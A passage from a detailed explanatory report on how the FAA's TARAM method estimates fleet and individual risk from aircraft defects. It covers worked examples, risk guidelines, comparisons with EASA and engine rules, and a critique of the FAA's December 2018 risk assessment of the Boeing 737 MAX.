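This is above the FAA's guideline of 0.02, though the individual risk is far below its own guideline. In the example, the defect therefore appears to warrant an AD, with the ordinary period for public comment.

The three probabilities in the chain have different origins. The 1 in 9 comes from the service record. The 9 in 10 is a judgment based on the dust and other flammable material around the units, which the cabin crew could not easily reach. The 1 in 20 is a judgment that the engineer made after talking to senior colleagues. But the worksheet for the same example describes the chance of an uncontrolled fire as 1 in 4. The choice changes the results as follows:

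| | Fire after 1 in 20 burn-throughs | Fire after 1 in 4 burn-throughs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Expected crashes | 0.044 | 0.22 |
| Fleet risk (weighted events) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Expected deaths | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Individual risk per flight hour | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Weighted events during the two-year control program | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The formulas only multiply their inputs, so every result rises fivefold. The handbook comments that the fleet risk is not far above the guideline, so other considerations could have changed the recommendation. That comment would be hard to defend if the fleet risk were 0.15, which is seven and a half times the guideline.

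The main results in the worksheet follow from 1 in 20, but some of the surrounding text fits 1 in 4 better. A note gives the risk during the control program as very close to 0.02, which is roughly true of the 0.015 that results from 1 in 4, but not of the 0.003 that results from 1 in 20. According to the text, the fleet would reach the control program's limit in less than three years. The formula gives about 960 days with 1 in 4, and about 4,790 days, or 13 years, with 1 in 20. The worksheet gives 400 days, which doesn't follow from either probability. The manufacturer's plan takes an average of 730 days per aircraft, so an engineer who relied on the 400-day figure would wrongly conclude that the plan was too slow.

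The example probably mixes two versions. A reviewer of a real analysis would have to check for this kind of mistake, because a fleet risk of 0.03 looks equally plausible with either fire probability.

The measured probability is also uncertain because it is based on one burn-through in nine cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 0.3% to 48%.

### Estimating frequency from few or no events

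When a condition has occurred several times, the engineer divides the number of occurrences by the hours flown. When it has never occurred, this would give a frequency of zero, which is too optimistic for a failure that everyone agrees is possible. The FAA's suggested alternative is:

F = 0.693 ÷ total hours flown

The number is the natural logarithm of 2. Dividing it by the fleet's total hours gives the occurrence rate at which the fleet would have had an even chance of flying those hours without an occurrence. For a fleet with 8.64 million hours and no occurrences, that rate is 8 in 100 million per hour.

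The estimate depends heavily on how many hours the fleet has flown. A new type with 100,000 hours gets an estimate of 7 in a million, 86 times higher, even if it is just as reliable. The estimate is a middle value, not an upper limit. If the true rate were about four times the estimate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no occurrences. The first failure raises the estimate by only 44%, from 0.693 divided by the hours flown to 1 divided by the hours flown.

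### Hidden failures and design errors

A failure that nobody notices can endanger many flights, so the engineer has to increase its frequency to account for them:

effective frequency ≈ F × (1 + average hidden time ÷ average flight time)

Suppose mechanics check a backup valve every 500 flight hours. A failed valve stays hidden for 250 hours on average, or 125 two-hour flights, so the effective frequency is 126 times the failure rate. The handbook has a similar formula for equipment that operators may legally leave broken for a limited time.

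A design error that exists in every aircraft does not occur at any particular moment, so the engineer uses the frequency of another event in the chain. Suppose the software on every aircraft of a type reacts dangerously when a certain sensor fails. The frequency is then the sensor's failure rate, and the conditional probability covers everything that follows, including the crew's response.

If the sensor fails once in a million hours and one crew in 100 then loses control, the error causes one accident in 100 million hours. If one crew in ten loses control, the rate is one in 10 million. Repair records can show how often the sensor fails. But until many crews have faced the failure, engineers have to use simulator tests or judgment to estimate how pilots will react, and the result depends on that estimate. The handbook mentions human reliability as a typical input to vary when testing how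 sensitive the result is to its inputs.

### Parts that wear out

For metal fatigue and other wear-out problems, TARAM usually replaces the constant rate with the Weibull distribution:

share of parts that have failed by age t = 1 − exp[−(t ÷ η)^β]

The scale η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and the shape β determines how quickly the failure rate changes with age. A β of 1 gives a constant rate. The FAA's standard value for fatigue in aluminum is 4, so the failure rate increases eightfold when the part's age doubles. With standard β values for common metals, engineers can estimate η from only a few known cracks.

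For each aircraft, the engineer calculates the probability of failure during the period, given that the aircraft has survived so far. Adding these probabilities gives the number of aircraft that would develop the failure if nobody found it first. The handbook then multiplies by ND, the probability that the defect goes undetected until it causes an accident or an obvious major failure:

Fleet risk in weighted events = expected failures × ND × CP × FIR

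To calculate individual risk, the FAA replaces the constant frequency with the failure rate at the relevant age. According to the National Academies, the agency uses the rate for the oldest aircraft at retirement, when the rate is highest.

The handbook's example has 53 cargo aircraft with an average age of almost 35 years. Ground staff noticed fuel leaks on three of them, which led to the discovery of cracks in a wing spar, one of the main beams that carry the wing's load. In the calculation, a failure means a crack large enough to break the wing during ordinary flight. The engineer estimates that the known cracks would have reached this size after another 5,000 flights. This definition lets the engineer count the uninspected aircraft as survivors, because none of them has broken up in flight, although some may have small cracks.

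The engineer forecasts that 3.2 aircraft would develop a crack of this size before retirement. The engineer also estimates that 1 in 20 such cracks would go undetected and that an undetected crack would kill everyone aboard, so the fleet risk is 0.16 weighted events. If every crack went undetected, the risk would be 3.2.

The FAA warns engineers against assuming that cracks will go unnoticed, because people have found almost all of them before an accident. That is a good reason to assume a low chance that a crack goes undetected, but the three leaks are weak evidence for a chance as low as 1 in 20. If a third of cracks went undetected, there would still be a 30% chance of catching the first three.

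### Best estimates and sensitivity studies

The FAA tells engineers not to add a safety margin to their estimates. If the data are insufficient, they should give their best estimate of the true value and record how they reached it. Deliberate caution can make a defect look more dangerous than it is and divert the agency's limited resources from more serious problems, while unrealistic optimism can hide a danger. But EASA wants some caution in these estimates.

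The FAA's rule is sensible for ranking defects. An engineer who doubled four inputs to be cautious would get 16 times the risk, so the defect with the most cautious analyst could get attention first. The rule is harder to defend for deciding whether people should keep flying on the aircraft, because underestimating the risk may lead to deaths, while overestimating it may lead to an unnecessary repair. The FAA leaves the review board to allow for this difference, which the board can do only if the engineer explains how uncertain the estimate is.

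"Best estimate" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the most likely value, the middle one or the average. Suppose the engineer in the entertainment example thinks 1 in 20 and 1 in 4 are equally likely. The average is 0.15, which gives a fleet risk of 0.09 weighted events, three times the figure in the worksheet. Fleet risk is meant to be an expected value, so the average is the right choice. An engineer who picks the more familiar of two plausible values could substantially understate the fleet risk.

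The handbook recommends, but does not require, a sensitivity study to deal with uncertainty. The engineer chooses a low and a high value for an uncertain input, documents the reasons for both, and recalculates the risk with each. Varying the fire probability this way could give the review board a range of 0.03 to 0.15 weighted events instead of a single number.

It also advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs, because setting every input to its worst value at once could make an unrealistic worst case look like the likely outcome. That is reasonable, but the resulting range is narrower than the real uncertainty. For example, the chance of a fire and the 1 in 9 chance of a burn-through could both be too low, and a study that varied only the chance of a fire would not account for the uncertainty in the chance of a burn-through.

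### Checking the result against past events

Engineers must compare their results with what has already happened. For a constant failure rate, they calculate how many accidents the same assumptions would have predicted up to the present:

predicted past accidents = F × hours already flown × CP

If the condition has caused two accidents, the calculation should give about two. If the result is very different, the engineer reviews the data and assumptions. This check can catch a serious mistake, such as a conditional probability that implies 20 crashes in a fleet that has had none.

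This check is much less useful for rare accidents. In the entertainment example, the nine past short-circuits imply 0.045 expected crashes if a fire follows 1 in 20 burn-throughs, and 0.225 if it follows 1 in 4. Having no crashes would be unsurprising in either case, so the check can't show which probability is right.

For wear-out problems, the handbook gives a more specific rule. If there have been no accidents but the analysis predicts more than 0.5, the estimate is probably too high, and if it predicts several, it is certainly too high. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a clean record, because the chance of no accidents is still 61% if the correct expected number is 0.5, 37% if it is one, and 14% if it is two. An engineer who lowers the estimate whenever a fleet has been lucky will tend to underestimate the risk, and there is no equivalent rule for fleets that have been unlucky.

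Under the handbook, engineers may not change an input just to make the result agree with common opinion or past safety decisions. If they think a defect needs correction even though its calculated risk is slightly below the guideline, they can recommend an AD based on their judgment, but they must still give the board their best estimate of the risk.

### The 2011 edition and the 2025 draft

The FAA issued the first handbook on November 4, 2011. By March 2025, it had published the draft revision and an accompanying policy statement. Dickstein's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* asked members of MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts, to send their views on both by April 18. There is no clear evidence that the FAA has since finalized either one. The available copy of the revised handbook still has a placeholder instead of a date, and the policy statement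 is marked "DRAFT". The new policy would cancel the 2011 version, which presumably remains in force until then.

Most of the calculation has stayed the same, but the draft changes how the FAA counts harm. In the 2011 edition, as the National Academies describe it, engineers used weighted events to decide whether a defect needed correction, then switched to fatalities for the 90-day risk and the control program. The draft bases the choice on aircraft size, with engineers using fatalities for both decisions if at least 150 people are exposed and weighted events otherwise. The 2011 edition also had a more lenient guideline for cargo and other non-passenger fleets, which the draft's table of guidelines omits.

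The "injury ratio" is now called the "fatal injury ratio", and the "Outer Marker Time", which is the time until the fleet reaches the control program's limit, is now called the "management time for control program".

The draft also gives more guidance on uncertainty, describing the sensitivity study and when to use it. The National Academies found that the 2011 handbook did not explain how uncertainty should affect decisions, although the FAA's Seattle office sometimes tested different assumptions. But the draft's worksheet still has room for only one value per result, so a board member who looks only at that page will not see the range of results.

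The National Academies found that TARAM made no reference to the fault trees from certification, which are diagrams showing how combinations of failures could cause an accident. The draft also allows engineers to use these fault trees when historical or test data are lacking. It warns that the original analysts may have used different failure rates and exposure times, or made conservative assumptions unsuitable for a best estimate.

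The National Academies also considered the 2011 handbook vague about when to calculate individual risk for unusually dangerous flights. The draft is much clearer because it sets a minimum of ten expected flights.

The draft still needs editing. The entertainment example refers once to 704 aircraft in a fleet of 562, and the wear-out example uses a more lenient guideline for its cargo fleet that the new table omits. Under the new guideline, the control program in that example would fail the test, although the handbook says it passes.

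## How much risk the FAA accepts while a fix is rolled out

The FAA compares the results of a TARAM analysis with a table of guidelines in its draft handbook, first to decide whether to require a correction and then to check whether operators will complete it soon enough.

| | Remaining life of the fleet, if nobody corrects the defect | During the control program |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk, 150 or more people exposed | 3 deaths | 3 deaths |
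| Fleet risk, fewer than 150 people exposed | 0.02 weighted events | 0.02 weighted events |
| Fleet risk, when preventing a second catastrophic accident | – | 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events |
| Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | Urgent action considered above 1 in a million, no passenger service above 1 in 100,000 |

The FAA considers mandatory action if either figure in the first column is exceeded. The two fleet guidelines are equal for an aircraft carrying 150 people, where three deaths is 0.02 weighted events. At any other size, the FAA uses the unit that gives the stricter limit. With 400 people aboard, that limit is three deaths, or 0.0075 weighted events. The airliner in the entertainment-unit example carries 78 people, so 0.02 weighted events is stricter, at about 1.6 deaths.

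The FAA acts if a defect is expected to cause three deaths over several decades, yet it accepts the same number during a two-year repair. This makes more sense if the rule is a limit on all future deaths from one defect. If the expected total stays below three for the rest of the fleet's life, the FAA has no reason under the risk guideline to issue an order. Otherwise, operators have to correct the defect before the expected total reaches three. The FAA generally assumes that the risk left after a full correction is negligible.

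The weakness of this rule is that a defect just above the first limit can have a very distant deadline. If a fleet of constant size is expected to suffer four deaths at a steady rate over 20 years, the expected total takes 15 years to reach three. The FAA therefore tells its staff to correct unacceptable risk "as soon as reasonably practical", taking into account normal maintenance intervals, the supply of parts and other operational factors. The limit is the most risk the FAA considers acceptable, and operators are not meant to use all of it.

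### How the fleet guideline relates to the certification target

For a fairly large fleet, the guideline is close to the certification target. Suppose 500 aircraft will each fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years with 150 people aboard, and a failure would kill 68% of the people on the aircraft. Expected deaths over the 20 years reach three if the failure causes about one accident per billion flight hours, which is also the certification target for a catastrophic failure condition.

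A fleet of 50 aircraft would reach the guideline only if the failure were ten times as frequent as the target allows. With 1,000 aircraft, a design that met its target exactly would have twice the guideline's fleet risk. Whether a missed target leads to an airworthiness directive therefore depends heavily on how many aircraft are flying and how much longer they will fly.

This match may be a coincidence. The FAA explains the origin of its figures in two sentences, saying that the figures address the requirements of its order and reflect its risk-management policies "to the extent possible". It does not explain why it chose three deaths instead of one or ten. EASA's figures also rest on judgment, but its guidance shows the arithmetic that connects them to the certification target.

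The FAA's guidelines count only deaths. If a defect is expected to injure people but not kill them, the guidelines give no standard figure, and the manager of the responsible certification branch decides case by case whether the risk justifies a correction.

### Limits on individual risk

The individual-risk guidelines matter mainly for small fleets. If each aircraft carries 150 people and each person's risk of death is 1 in a million per flight hour, three deaths are expected over 20,000 flight hours. A fleet of 500 aircraft flies that many hours in five days, while a fleet of ten takes eight months. The fleet limit alone would let passengers on the smaller fleet face that hourly risk for the full eight months.

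The FAA wants its staff to consider urgent action and to minimize passenger flights "to the extent practical" when a defect gives each person on board more than a 1 in a million chance of dying per flight hour. It says large aircraft should not carry commercial passengers for any period if that risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. At that limit, each person on a two-hour flight has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying from the defect.

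The handbook's example of cracked wing spars on cargo aircraft shows how the two measures can conflict. The individual risk during the control program is 1.8 in a million. The FAA notes that in a passenger fleet, this level of risk would override the time allowed by the fleet limit and call for something like an immediately adopted rule.

Freighters have no such guideline, so there is no numerical limit on their crews' own risk during the repair. The FAA still suggests considering an immediate order to inspect the cargo fleet, because it would expect 0.7 aircraft to develop a dangerous crack during the program if nobody found it.

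### Preventing a second accident

When the control program is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight, the fleet limit for the initial response falls by two-thirds, to one death or 0.0067 weighted events.

The FAA gives no reason for the reduction. An accident is strong evidence that a defect is dangerous, but the engineer should already have raised the risk estimate to reflect it. The lower limit therefore means the FAA also tolerates less risk of a repeat. This seems sensible right after a crash, when investigators may not know the cause and an estimate based on a single accident could be far too low.

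Suppose a fleet has flown 1.5 million hours when a defect causes its first crash, which kills all 150 people aboard. Based on the service record alone, the estimated rate is one crash per 1.5 million hours. At that rate, the expected number of further deaths reaches one after another 10,000 hours, which a fleet of 500 aircraft flies in less than three days. The ordinary limit would allow 30,000 hours, or about a week. In either case, the FAA would need to reduce the risk almost immediately or have good evidence that a second crash was much less likely than the first.

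### How much time is available

If the failure rate and the fleet's size are constant, the engineer can calculate the time available for a control program by dividing the limit by the risk per day, using the inputs from the fleet-risk formula:

Available days, 150 or more people = 3 ÷ (F × U × Σ × CP × FIR × EO)

Available days, fewer than 150 people = 0.02 ÷ (F × U × Σ × CP × FIR)

The calculation assumes that no AD will take effect, but the engineer counts any voluntary repairs that operators can reasonably be expected to make.

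The limit covers the risk the fleet accumulates from the review board's decision until the repair is installed. It does not cover risk accumulated earlier, such as during a year-long investigation or while the board postpones its decision.

In the entertainment-unit example, the manufacturer needs a year to prepare the replacement kits, and the FAA expects to finish the AD in the same year. Operators then have two years to install the kits and take one year on average. The control program therefore takes two years per aircraft on average and uses about 15% of the limit, although the last aircraft may fly uncorrected for three years.

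The worksheet gives the fleet 400 days to reach its limit instead of about 4,800. A quick formula that the FAA provides for a first guess confirms the longer period:

1.8 × 78 people ÷ 0.029 expected deaths in 90 days ≈ 4,840 days

Even this is probably too short, because production ends after three years and the fleet then shrinks. If the fleet shrank steadily to nothing over the following 30 years, the available time would be about 16 years. An error by a factor of 12 makes the figure useless even for planning, though the FAA says high accuracy is unnecessary because the figure is for planning and the board judges the program by its calculated risk.

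When parts wear out, the risk per day rises, so the engineer can't find the allowed period by dividing the risk limit by a fixed daily risk. Instead, the engineer tries different periods until the total risk matches the limit. In the wing-spar example, the first guess is 848 days and the final answer is 782, both based on an older limit of 0.04 weighted events. Under the draft's limit of 0.02, the fleet would have a little over 400 days, but the control program needs an average of 726 days per aircraft.

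If a control program falls behind schedule, the total risk from a defect with a constant failure rate grows, although the daily risk stays the same. The review board has to agree before FAA staff shorten the planned compliance time or let the program exceed the limit.

In urgent cases, the FAA uses the time needed to issue an emergency or immediately adopted AD instead of calculating the available time. This is reasonable when the agency is acting as fast as it can, but it means the fleet limit has the least influence on the most dangerous defects, unless the engineer also calculates the risk that remains after the first AD.

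### How an interim measure extends the deadline

An inspection or operating restriction can reduce the risk while the manufacturer designs a permanent repair. The engineer then recalculates the available time, using the original risk until the interim measure takes effect and the reduced risk afterwards.

Suppose a fleet would reach its risk limit in 100 days, and operators take an average of 20 days to start an inspection that removes 90% of the risk. The first 20 days use up 20% of the limit. The remaining 80% would have lasted 80 days at the original risk, but it lasts 800 days at one-tenth of that risk. The inspection therefore extends the deadline from 100 days to 820 days, an increase of almost two years.

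As with EASA's reaction times, the deadline is only as reliable as the estimate of how well the interim measure works. If the inspection removed only half the risk, the fleet would have 180 days instead of 820.

Sometimes the final correction reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The engineer then compares the remaining risk with the guidelines again, and the board decides whether to require further action.

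### Why the figures are only guidelines

The FAA says the figures in its table are not thresholds that "limit or compel safety action". Confidence in the calculated values varies widely, and the review board is supposed to account for this. The entertainment unit's fleet risk is either 0.03 or 0.15 weighted events, depending on one disputed fire probability, so a fixed limit would imply more precision than the method has. The board is still meant to put risk ahead of its other considerations, and the FAA expects few recommendations to depart from the guidelines.

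The draft policy statement gives FAA employees less latitude over the method than over its results. They should not depart from the policy without the agreement of the office that issued it. The director of the FAA's Policy and Standards Division can approve exceptions. The policy does not bind the public or restrict the FAA's power to find that a condition is unsafe.

A good safety record during past control programs is weak evidence that the limits were appropriate or that the FAA kept to them. Three expected deaths in an aircraft with 150 people aboard usually means about a 3% chance of a crash that kills around 100 of them. Even if the board accepted ten times the limit, there would be about a 75% chance of no crash.

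### The same defect under European and American rules

Suppose 500 aircraft have a defect that causes one catastrophe per million flight hours. Each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year with 150 people aboard, and a catastrophe kills 68% of them, or 102 people.

Flight hours per year: 500 × 3,000 = 1.5 million

Expected catastrophes per year: 1.5

Expected deaths per year: 1.5 × 102 = 153

Time to three expected deaths: 3 ÷ 153 = 0.0196 years, or about 7 days

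EASA's reaction table allows an average of 150 flight hours, or about 18 days. The European limit for the whole fleet would allow 200 hours, so it does not shorten the deadline.

The comparison comes out differently for other fleet sizes:

| Aircraft | FAA fleet limit | European average | Expected catastrophes, FAA | Expected catastrophes, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 days | 18 days | 0.029 | 0.0075 |
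| 196 | 18 days | 18 days | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 7 days | 18 days | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 12 days | 0.029 | 0.1 |

The European limit is stricter for fleets of fewer than about 196 aircraft. The FAA divides a fixed amount of risk across the fleet, so each aircraft gets more time when the fleet is smaller. EASA allows every aircraft the same 1.5 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, however small the fleet is. If 196 aircraft use their full allowances, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.029, the FAA's limit for this defect. The European total grows with the fleet until it reaches 0.1 at about 670 aircraft.

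The crossover point depends on how many people die, because the FAA counts deaths and EASA counts accidents. If the aircraft carried 300 people and the same share of them died, the crossover would fall to 98 aircraft. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people it would stay at 196, since the FAA then uses weighted events. The frequency of the defect doesn't affect the crossover, because doubling it halves the time under both systems.

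The European rule is easier to justify to an individual passenger, who has no reason to accept longer exposure just because the aircraft type is rare. The American rule is better at limiting total deaths, at least on paper. Seven days is too short to issue an ordinary AD with public comment, let alone complete a permanent repair. The FAA would have to act urgently, and in urgent cases its handbook sets aside the fleet limit. For large fleets, the two systems therefore probably differ less in practice than they appear to in the table.

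For the most dangerous defects, the European cap is lower than the FAA's. EASA sees grounding as the only option above 2 catastrophes per million flight hours. The FAA's upper limit on individual risk corresponds to almost 15 catastrophes per million flight hours, if 68% of those aboard die. Between these two rates, the FAA's guidelines call for urgent action and as few passenger flights as practical, but they do not rule out passenger service.

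### The separate method for engines

The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessments of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations* (2003), usually called AC 39-8, describes a separate method for engine defects. The FAA lists the document as active. It also covers propellers, fuel systems, thrust reversers, and auxiliary power units, which are small turbines that supply power but no thrust.

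The method began with an industry working group in 1991. The group collected ten years of records on engine, propeller and auxiliary power unit failures and sorted them by cause and severity. The severity scale now runs from level 1 (minor) to level 5 (catastrophic). Engineers use these records to calculate a hazard ratio, the probability that a given kind of failure leads to an event of a given level. It serves the same purpose as TARAM's conditional probability, with the advantage that the industry has recorded many engine failures.

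Engineers multiply the expected number of failures by the hazard ratio to get the "risk factor". If they expect ten failures during a control program and one in 20 leads to a level 4 event, the risk factor is 0.5 events. They compare it with one set of guidelines for the long term and another for the control program. According to a draft replacement for AC 39-8, the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*, each set limits both the expected number of events across the affected fleet and the risk per flight.

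Under the 2003 guidance, a condition is unsafe only if its probability fails both the long-term guidelines and the intent of the certification standards. An engine type can therefore miss its certification target without having an unsafe condition. The draft's wording could also mean that failing either test is enough. Both versions include serious injuries as well as deaths, so a defect likely to break bones can count as unsafe even if nobody is expected to die.

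The engine guidance also calls for more caution about weak data than TARAM does. When engineers cannot justify a critical assumption, the FAA's engine guidance calls for them to add a safety margin or show that the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, whereas TARAM forbids deliberate safety margins. The FAA has no obvious reason to treat a doubtful estimate differently for an engine than for a wing.

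Engineers rank possible corrections mainly by how much they reduce risk, but may accept a slightly riskier option if the safer one is much more burdensome. The 2003 text adds that some very effective corrections may not be in the public interest because they cost more than they are worth. The draft drops that sentence but still allows small increases in risk to avoid a large burden.

AC 39-8 illustrates a staged control program with an accident in which a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deployed in flight. Investigators could not readily determine why it had deployed or why the pilot had lost control, but operators could remove the danger immediately by locking the reversers. The FAA later allowed them to unlock the reversers if mechanics checked the system regularly, and a design change permanently corrected the problem.

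When engineers reassess the risk between stages of a fix, they are not allowed to use the time already elapsed to justify unduly extending the program. They have to count the whole period from the first action to the last. Otherwise, a manufacturer could get a new risk allowance with each interim measure and never reach the permanent repair.

Under the 2003 guidance, the FAA no longer considers a condition unsafe while an approved control program is addressing it. This makes it easier to explain why the aircraft may keep flying, but the defect is still there and can still kill people. In the draft replacement, the FAA acknowledges more openly that the unsafe condition has not been fully resolved and says that operation "may be acceptable" during the program.

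In 2003, the FAA called grounding "rarely necessary" while investigators are still looking for the cause, and reserved it for cases where immediate action is needed and no other effective option would be less burdensome. The draft omits the prediction that grounding will be rare and the reference to burden. Its only criteria are whether immediate action is necessary and whether anything else would be effective.

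## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes, and the review that followed

In December 2018, five weeks after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA used TARAM to calculate the risk that the same defect would cause more crashes. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a repair, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Congress later published the FAA's calculation, so outsiders can compare it with what happened.

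Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it is sharply critical of Boeing and the FAA.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than earlier 737 engines and sit in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions.

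MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activates when a sensor measures too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has more than one of these sensors, but MCAS used only the one connected to the flight computer active on that flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down during normal flight.

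Boeing described how MCAS worked in slides from November 2018, published in a hearing record by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). One activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about nine seconds. Pilots could override it with the trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS would start again if the sensor still read high. If they did not fully undo each movement, the movements could add up to more than they could counter by pulling on the control column. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

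Boeing's design therefore depended on the crew. Its officials later told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS was not a single point of failure, because the trained pilot was part of the system. But most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

### The emergency directive of November 7

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued an emergency AD on November 7. According to FlightGlobal, the agency warned that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could make the stabilizer push the nose down, and it required airlines to inform pilots of the recovery procedure. The AD did not mention MCAS. The FAA later told the House committee that it had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft.

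Three days later, under pressure from airlines, Boeing sent its customers a description of MCAS, including its ability to activate repeatedly. The press reported on it within 48 hours.

On November 15, a Boeing safety board classified the defect as a safety issue, judging that the chance of losing an aircraft was greater than one in a billion per flight. According to Boeing's slides, the crew might also face a stick shaker warning of a stall, heavier controls, and a message that the airspeed readings disagreed, all at the same time.

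The FAA regarded the AD as temporary from the start, and had already decided that the permanent fix would be a change to the MCAS design. On November 27, a Boeing official told the pilots' union that the new software might take about six weeks.

### The assessment of December 3

The FAA completed its TARAM analysis on December 3, and the review board in Seattle considered it on December 11. The analysis assumed that the AD was in force but MCAS remained uncorrected. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact results, and the House committee gives most of the inputs.

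| Input or result | Value |
|---|---|
| Aircraft expected over the life of the program | 4,800 |
| Service life | 30 years |
| Crews that fail to respond correctly | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths for each person aboard, including bystanders | 1.05 |
| Expected crashes if nobody corrects MCAS | 15.4 |
| Expected deaths if nobody corrects MCAS | 2,921 |

According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), a correct response meant following the airworthiness directive and reacting within ten seconds.

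The expected deaths were almost 1,000 times the FAA's guideline of three, so the case for a mandatory correction was overwhelming. On these figures, the case for grounding was weaker than the total suggests. The House committee's figure of one fatal accident every two years is an average for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Boeing had delivered about 240 by the time of the Lion Air crash and roughly 280 by early December. At the same rate, 280 aircraft would average one crash every 33 years.

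The important question for the review board was how much risk the fleet would accumulate before Boeing's software was ready.

### The risk estimated for the repair period

The form presented to the review board describes the fleet risk during the control program as "sufficiently low" for the aircraft to keep flying until operators installed the new software. The calculated risk appears to be 2.01 deaths, compared with a limit of three, but the published scan is poor and the 2.01 is uncertain.

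It is possible to check what 2.01 would mean. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the total exposure is 144,000 aircraft-years, and the FAA's estimate works out as follows:

Expected deaths per aircraft-year: 2,921 ÷ 144,000 ≈ 0.02

Exposure that produces 2.01 deaths: about 99 aircraft-years

Exposure that produces three deaths: about 148 aircraft-years

A fleet of 280 aircraft accumulates 99 aircraft-years in a little over four months, so the figure makes sense if the FAA expected the repair by about early April 2019 and ignored new deliveries.

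Neither assumption held. The House committee says the FAA expected the software by July, and Boeing was delivering about 34 aircraft a month. At that rate of growth, expected deaths would reach three around the end of April and about 4.6 by the beginning of July. The repair plan would then have exceeded the FAA's limit even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA may have moved the date to July after the December assessment, in which case it should have repeated the calculation.

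The figure for individual risk during the repair is even harder to read in the scan. It looks like 2.82 in a million per flight hour, which would have been high enough for the FAA to consider urgent action. But an average that high would mean each aircraft flew only 40 hours a year, whereas 2.82 in 100 million would mean a realistic 4,000 or so. Either the exponent is wrong, or the FAA calculated the higher figure for a small group of unusually risky flights.

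### The estimate compared with the first crash

The hourly crash rate follows from the same inputs, assuming that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year:

Lifetime flight hours: 4,800 × 30 × 3,000 = 432 million

Crashes per flight hour: 15.4 ÷ 432 million ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This is one crash in 28 million hours, or one in 37 million if each aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year.

The fleet had flown far fewer hours when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. The MAX had been in passenger service for 17 months, and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft. Steady deliveries would give 170 aircraft-years, or around 510,000 flight hours, but deliveries sped up over time, so the real total was probably lower.

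The service record was therefore about one crash in 510,000 hours, 55 times the rate in the FAA's estimate. This ratio does not depend on how many hours a year the aircraft flew. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in 510,000 hours was about 2%.

One crash gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from one crash in 20 million hours to one in 92,000. The FAA's estimated rate is slightly below this range.

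Given this gap, the estimate was plausible only if the AD had made the aircraft dozens of times safer or the Lion Air crash had been very bad luck. The gap does not prove that the estimate was wrong, because the crash happened before the AD. TARAM's check against past events is also inconclusive, because the crews in the estimate had received instructions that the Lion Air crew had not.

### Why one crew in a hundred was doubtful

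If crew response was the only step between a false MCAS activation and a crash, 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet. That is one every 94 aircraft-years, or about one every four months for a fleet of 280. The FAA's figures therefore implied that a crew would probably face a false activation before Boeing finished the repair, and the safety of the plan depended almost entirely on how that crew responded.

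There were good reasons to expect most crews to cope with an erroneous MCAS activation. Pilots train for a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving without a command, and the cutout switches that stop it also stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer. The AD had reminded them of the procedure, and newspapers around the world had reported on MCAS.

Unlike an ordinary runaway stabilizer, MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches and then started again. At the same time, the pilots had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings. The AD contained a procedure for them to follow but did not explain the system that was causing the trouble.

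In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents but told the House committee it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Although one test cannot establish a failure rate, the result was a strong reason to test ordinary crews before relying on 99 in 100 of them to handle a false activation.

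It is unclear how the FAA arrived at 1 in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative." He said that when he once needed a similar probability for a different defect, he asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average.

The next table shows how the results change with this one input. The third column scales the apparent 2.01 deaths, and the last column assumes a constant fleet of 280 aircraft.

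| Crews that fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected deaths during the repair | Time until three expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 2 | 6 months |
| 1 in 50 | 31 | 4 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 20 | 19 days |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 100 | 4 days |

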